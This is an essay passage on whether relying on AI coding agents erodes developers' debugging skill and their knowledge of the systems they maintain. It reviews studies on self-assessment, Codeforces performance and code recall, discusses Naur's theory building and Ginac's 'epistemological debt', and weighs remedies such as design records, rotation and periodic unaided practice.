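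The two answers can both be true, since someone can learn a new framework from an AI while getting worse at solving problems alone. But Jahan and colleagues caution that the responses do not establish a measurable change in developers' ability. The survey also did not ask whose skills had declined, so some respondents may have had colleagues in mind, and including skill degradation in the list of options may have prompted people to tick it.

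Developers can also misjudge their own work. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. A developer who hasn't debugged alone for a year has even less evidence about how well she can do it, because she has had no chance to notice herself failing.

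Opinions also differ between people who use AI and those who don't. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, eight of the nine non-users rated programming with AI lower overall than programming without it, compared with 30 of the 48 users.

Activity logs don't rely on developers' memory, but they don't measure ability either. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of data from the code editors of 800 developers. Those who used AI wrote and deleted much more code than those who didn't. A developer might delete generated code because she has spotted a subtle fault, or because it failed to run and she wants the agent to try again.

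### Whether reviewing counts as practice

No study seems to have tested experienced developers without AI both before and after a long period of using it. So nobody knows whether their ability to debug has fallen, or whether reviewing an agent's fixes is enough practice to maintain it.

The closest evidence on programmers concerns people who were still building their skill. Song Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he treated solving more problems on the first try, making fewer attempts per problem and making fewer quick debugging retries as likely signs of it. Among users with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly after ChatGPT's release had about 6% less improvement in their ratings.

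Users who had reached the elite contests showed no clear loss. Among those who had joined Codeforces in the AI era and reached the university contest, where they could not use AI, a stronger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that people who pass the AI-free qualifying rounds are the ones who use AI to support their practice, not replace it. But solving more problems on the first try can also reflect skill, so the pattern is an uncertain measure of AI use.

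An experiment with patent lawyers gives the best reason to think that experienced people can work with AI and keep their skills. Yao cites this three-month experiment, in which Autor and colleagues gave some lawyers an AI for drafting. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. The junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them scored either poorly or well. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts they were correcting. If so, a senior developer might also learn from an agent's fixes, but drafting a patent and finding a bug are different tasks.

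Other evidence suggests that checking answers teaches people less than it appears to. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people judged claims with AI help over several weeks. They were more accurate with the AI, but their accuracy before getting its help did not measurably improve, and their accuracy on new items right after using it fell over the weeks. The study did not involve code, and the paper notes that none of the research it reviews replaces testing how well people verify things after a delay.

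How much practice a reviewer gets probably depends on how she reviews. If she reproduces the lender's crash, guesses its cause and works out what the function should return before opening the diff, she practises most of what she would need to fix it herself. Reading fix A's explanation and checking that the two new lines match it only gives her practice in following an argument. A reviewer with many fixes waiting is more likely to review this way, so a team can't assume that a busy review queue keeps its developers in practice.

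Poor oversight would not prove that skills had faded, either. Vella and Blincoe cite research by Endsley and Kiris in which people were slower to take over when an automated decision aid failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people watching passively instead of working on the problem. A developer who oversaw a fix poorly for this reason might still do well on a bug she had worked on from the start.

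### Naur's theory of programming

A developer can keep all her skill and still misjudge a fix because she no longer knows the system. Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) explains why this knowledge is hard to replace. In Ginac's summary, Naur held that the essential part of a program is a theory in the minds of its programmers. Someone who has this theory can explain what the program does, change it and work out why it has failed. Documentation can't fully express the theory, so Naur said that a program "dies" when the team that holds the theory breaks up.

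For the lender, part of the theory is knowing why `late_share` returns `None` for a new borrower. The code shows that it does, but doesn't record that the credit team refused to treat new borrowers as perfect ones, or that an earlier proposal would have given them the best rate.

Ginac uses the term "epistemological debt" for the share of a system's behavior that none of its maintainers can currently explain. The term applies to an organization, whereas Sankaranarayanan's "epistemic debt" concerns how well one developer understands a system. Technical debt refers to shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Developers can reduce it by improving the code, but having an agent rewrite code that nobody understands only adds to epistemological debt.

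This debt can grow even when every fix is correct. Suppose the lender merges fix B and then dozens of other generated fixes over the next year. One of them makes the program ignore payments more than six years old, as the credit team's policy requires. A reviewer confirms that each fix does what it should.

A customer who repaid a loan perfectly seven years ago then asks why she didn't get the best rate. The program ignores all her payments because of their age, so `late_share` gets an empty list and returns `None`, and `choose_rate` gives her the standard rate, as the policy says it should. But the two fixes had different reviewers, and neither knew about the other, so nobody at the company can explain the result. A developer might mistake it for a bug and break a correct program by changing it.

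### How knowledge goes missing or out of date

Ginac describes two ways the debt grows. People who are new to a system may never form a theory of it because agents make the changes for them. He calls this non-construction, and it can happen to a developer with twenty years' experience who joined the project last month. For people who already have a theory, the system may change without them, so that what they know describes an older version even though they have forgotten nothing. He calls this divergence.

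His example of divergence is an engineer who built the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Over six months, she reviews and approves several generated changes to it, and all the tests pass. Then customers start being charged twice. Relying on her knowledge of the code, she goes straight to the check she designed to block duplicate payments, but it works and the fault is elsewhere. One of the changes had moved the code that creates each payment's identifying key. Every retry now gets a new key, so her check treats it as a new payment.

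Unlike the lender's fixes, one of these changes caused a fault. The engineer might also have missed it because she was tired or in a hurry. To find out, Ginac suggests asking the same person to diagnose faults in code she worked out herself and in code that changed without her, then telling her to check again. If she finds the fault on the second attempt, she probably wasn't paying enough attention the first time, but if she still can't find it in the changed code, she lacks current knowledge of that code.

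Both kinds of knowledge loss can happen at once, which makes the problem harder than the one Bainbridge described. The skilled operators she wrote about were still working while the next generation trained, so they could pass on what they knew. If senior developers also stop working through changes themselves, newcomers have fewer people to learn from. Ginac offers this as a hypothesis and has not tested it.

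There is some direct evidence that people remember less of the code they produce with AI. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 programming students. Those who used AI scored higher on the programming tasks (89% compared with 69%) but lower on a memory test of their code 48 hours later (39% compared with 52%). By then, 12 of the 29 students who used AI could not recall a single line, compared with one of the 26 who didn't. Students may remember a line without understanding why it is there, and results from student exercises may not apply to a system that someone maintains for years. But the experiment does show that the difference in memory can last longer than the session.

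Practitioners report similar problems at work. Jahan and colleagues interviewed 20 people, 16 of whom described difficulty recovering the reasons behind AI-generated code. One developer had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing them, still had not looked at every file. A survey respondent wrote that after an AI added functions nobody had asked for, "we lost the implementation knowledge".

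People also forget the reasons for code they wrote themselves, and colleagues leave, so these accounts don't show how much worse AI makes the problem. Ginac proposes comparing similar organisations that use AI to different extents. He predicts that those relying on it more will notice failures just as quickly but take longer to diagnose unfamiliar ones, and that their developers' lower scores on tests of system knowledge will explain the difference in diagnosis time. Nobody has carried out this study.

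### Ways to preserve skill and knowledge

Ginac separates measures that build understanding from those that only limit damage. An extra reviewer or a test on generated inputs might stop a bad fix but may not make anyone better able to explain the system. He doesn't claim to have validated any of his proposals.

**Design records** are the easiest way to preserve reasons. A useful record for fix B would state in two sentences that new borrowers get the standard rate and that the credit team decided this. Seven of the 16 interviewees who had trouble recovering the reasons for AI-generated code blamed missing comments or documentation. Jahan and colleagues suggest that coding assistants record their assumptions and design choices with each change, but they have not tested whether this helps later maintainers.

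Records also go out of date. According to Ginac, Amazon attributed one of its March 2026 incidents to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A team could reduce this risk by keeping the record beside the code and requiring an update whenever the code's behavior changes. If Naur is right, even an accurate record won't contain everything a maintainer needs to know.

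**Rotation** means moving developers between parts of a system so that several people know each one. With rotation, the lender would still have someone who understands its interest rates if one developer left. But each person has less time to learn any one part. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research from before coding agents which found that experience with a particular system raised productivity most and variety helped only up to a point. Rotation has not been tested as a remedy for knowledge lost through AI use. It might achieve little if developers let agents do the work in each new area.

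*Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that developers used to learn while searching for answers and comparing possible fixes, and that agents should help restore this incidental learning. This design proposal would face the same problem as required explanations, because a developer under pressure will want to skip the lesson.

**Periodic unaided work** addresses skill decay most directly. Ginac proposes that developers new to a system work out and defend a change without AI before they may use agents on that part of it. For important changes, such as those affecting a shared service or production data, people who already know the system would work through the change again themselves instead of only reviewing it. He acknowledges that this would slow delivery. The proposal is also untested, and nobody knows how much practice developers need to keep their skills.

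A team can limit the delay by practising on bugs that an agent has already fixed. A developer gets the old code and the bug report, finds the cause without AI, and then compares her answer with the merged fix. Bugs from her own system would also show her what has changed there, while bugs from an unfamiliar project would better test her general skill.

If the team records how long each diagnosis takes and whether it is right, it can repeat the exercise a year later with different bugs of similar difficulty and compare the results. With only a few developers and a few bugs, the comparison would be rough, and some developers might improve just because they had got used to the exercise. If several companies pooled results from teams that practise unaided and teams that don't, they could start to find out whether skills fade and whether practice prevents it.
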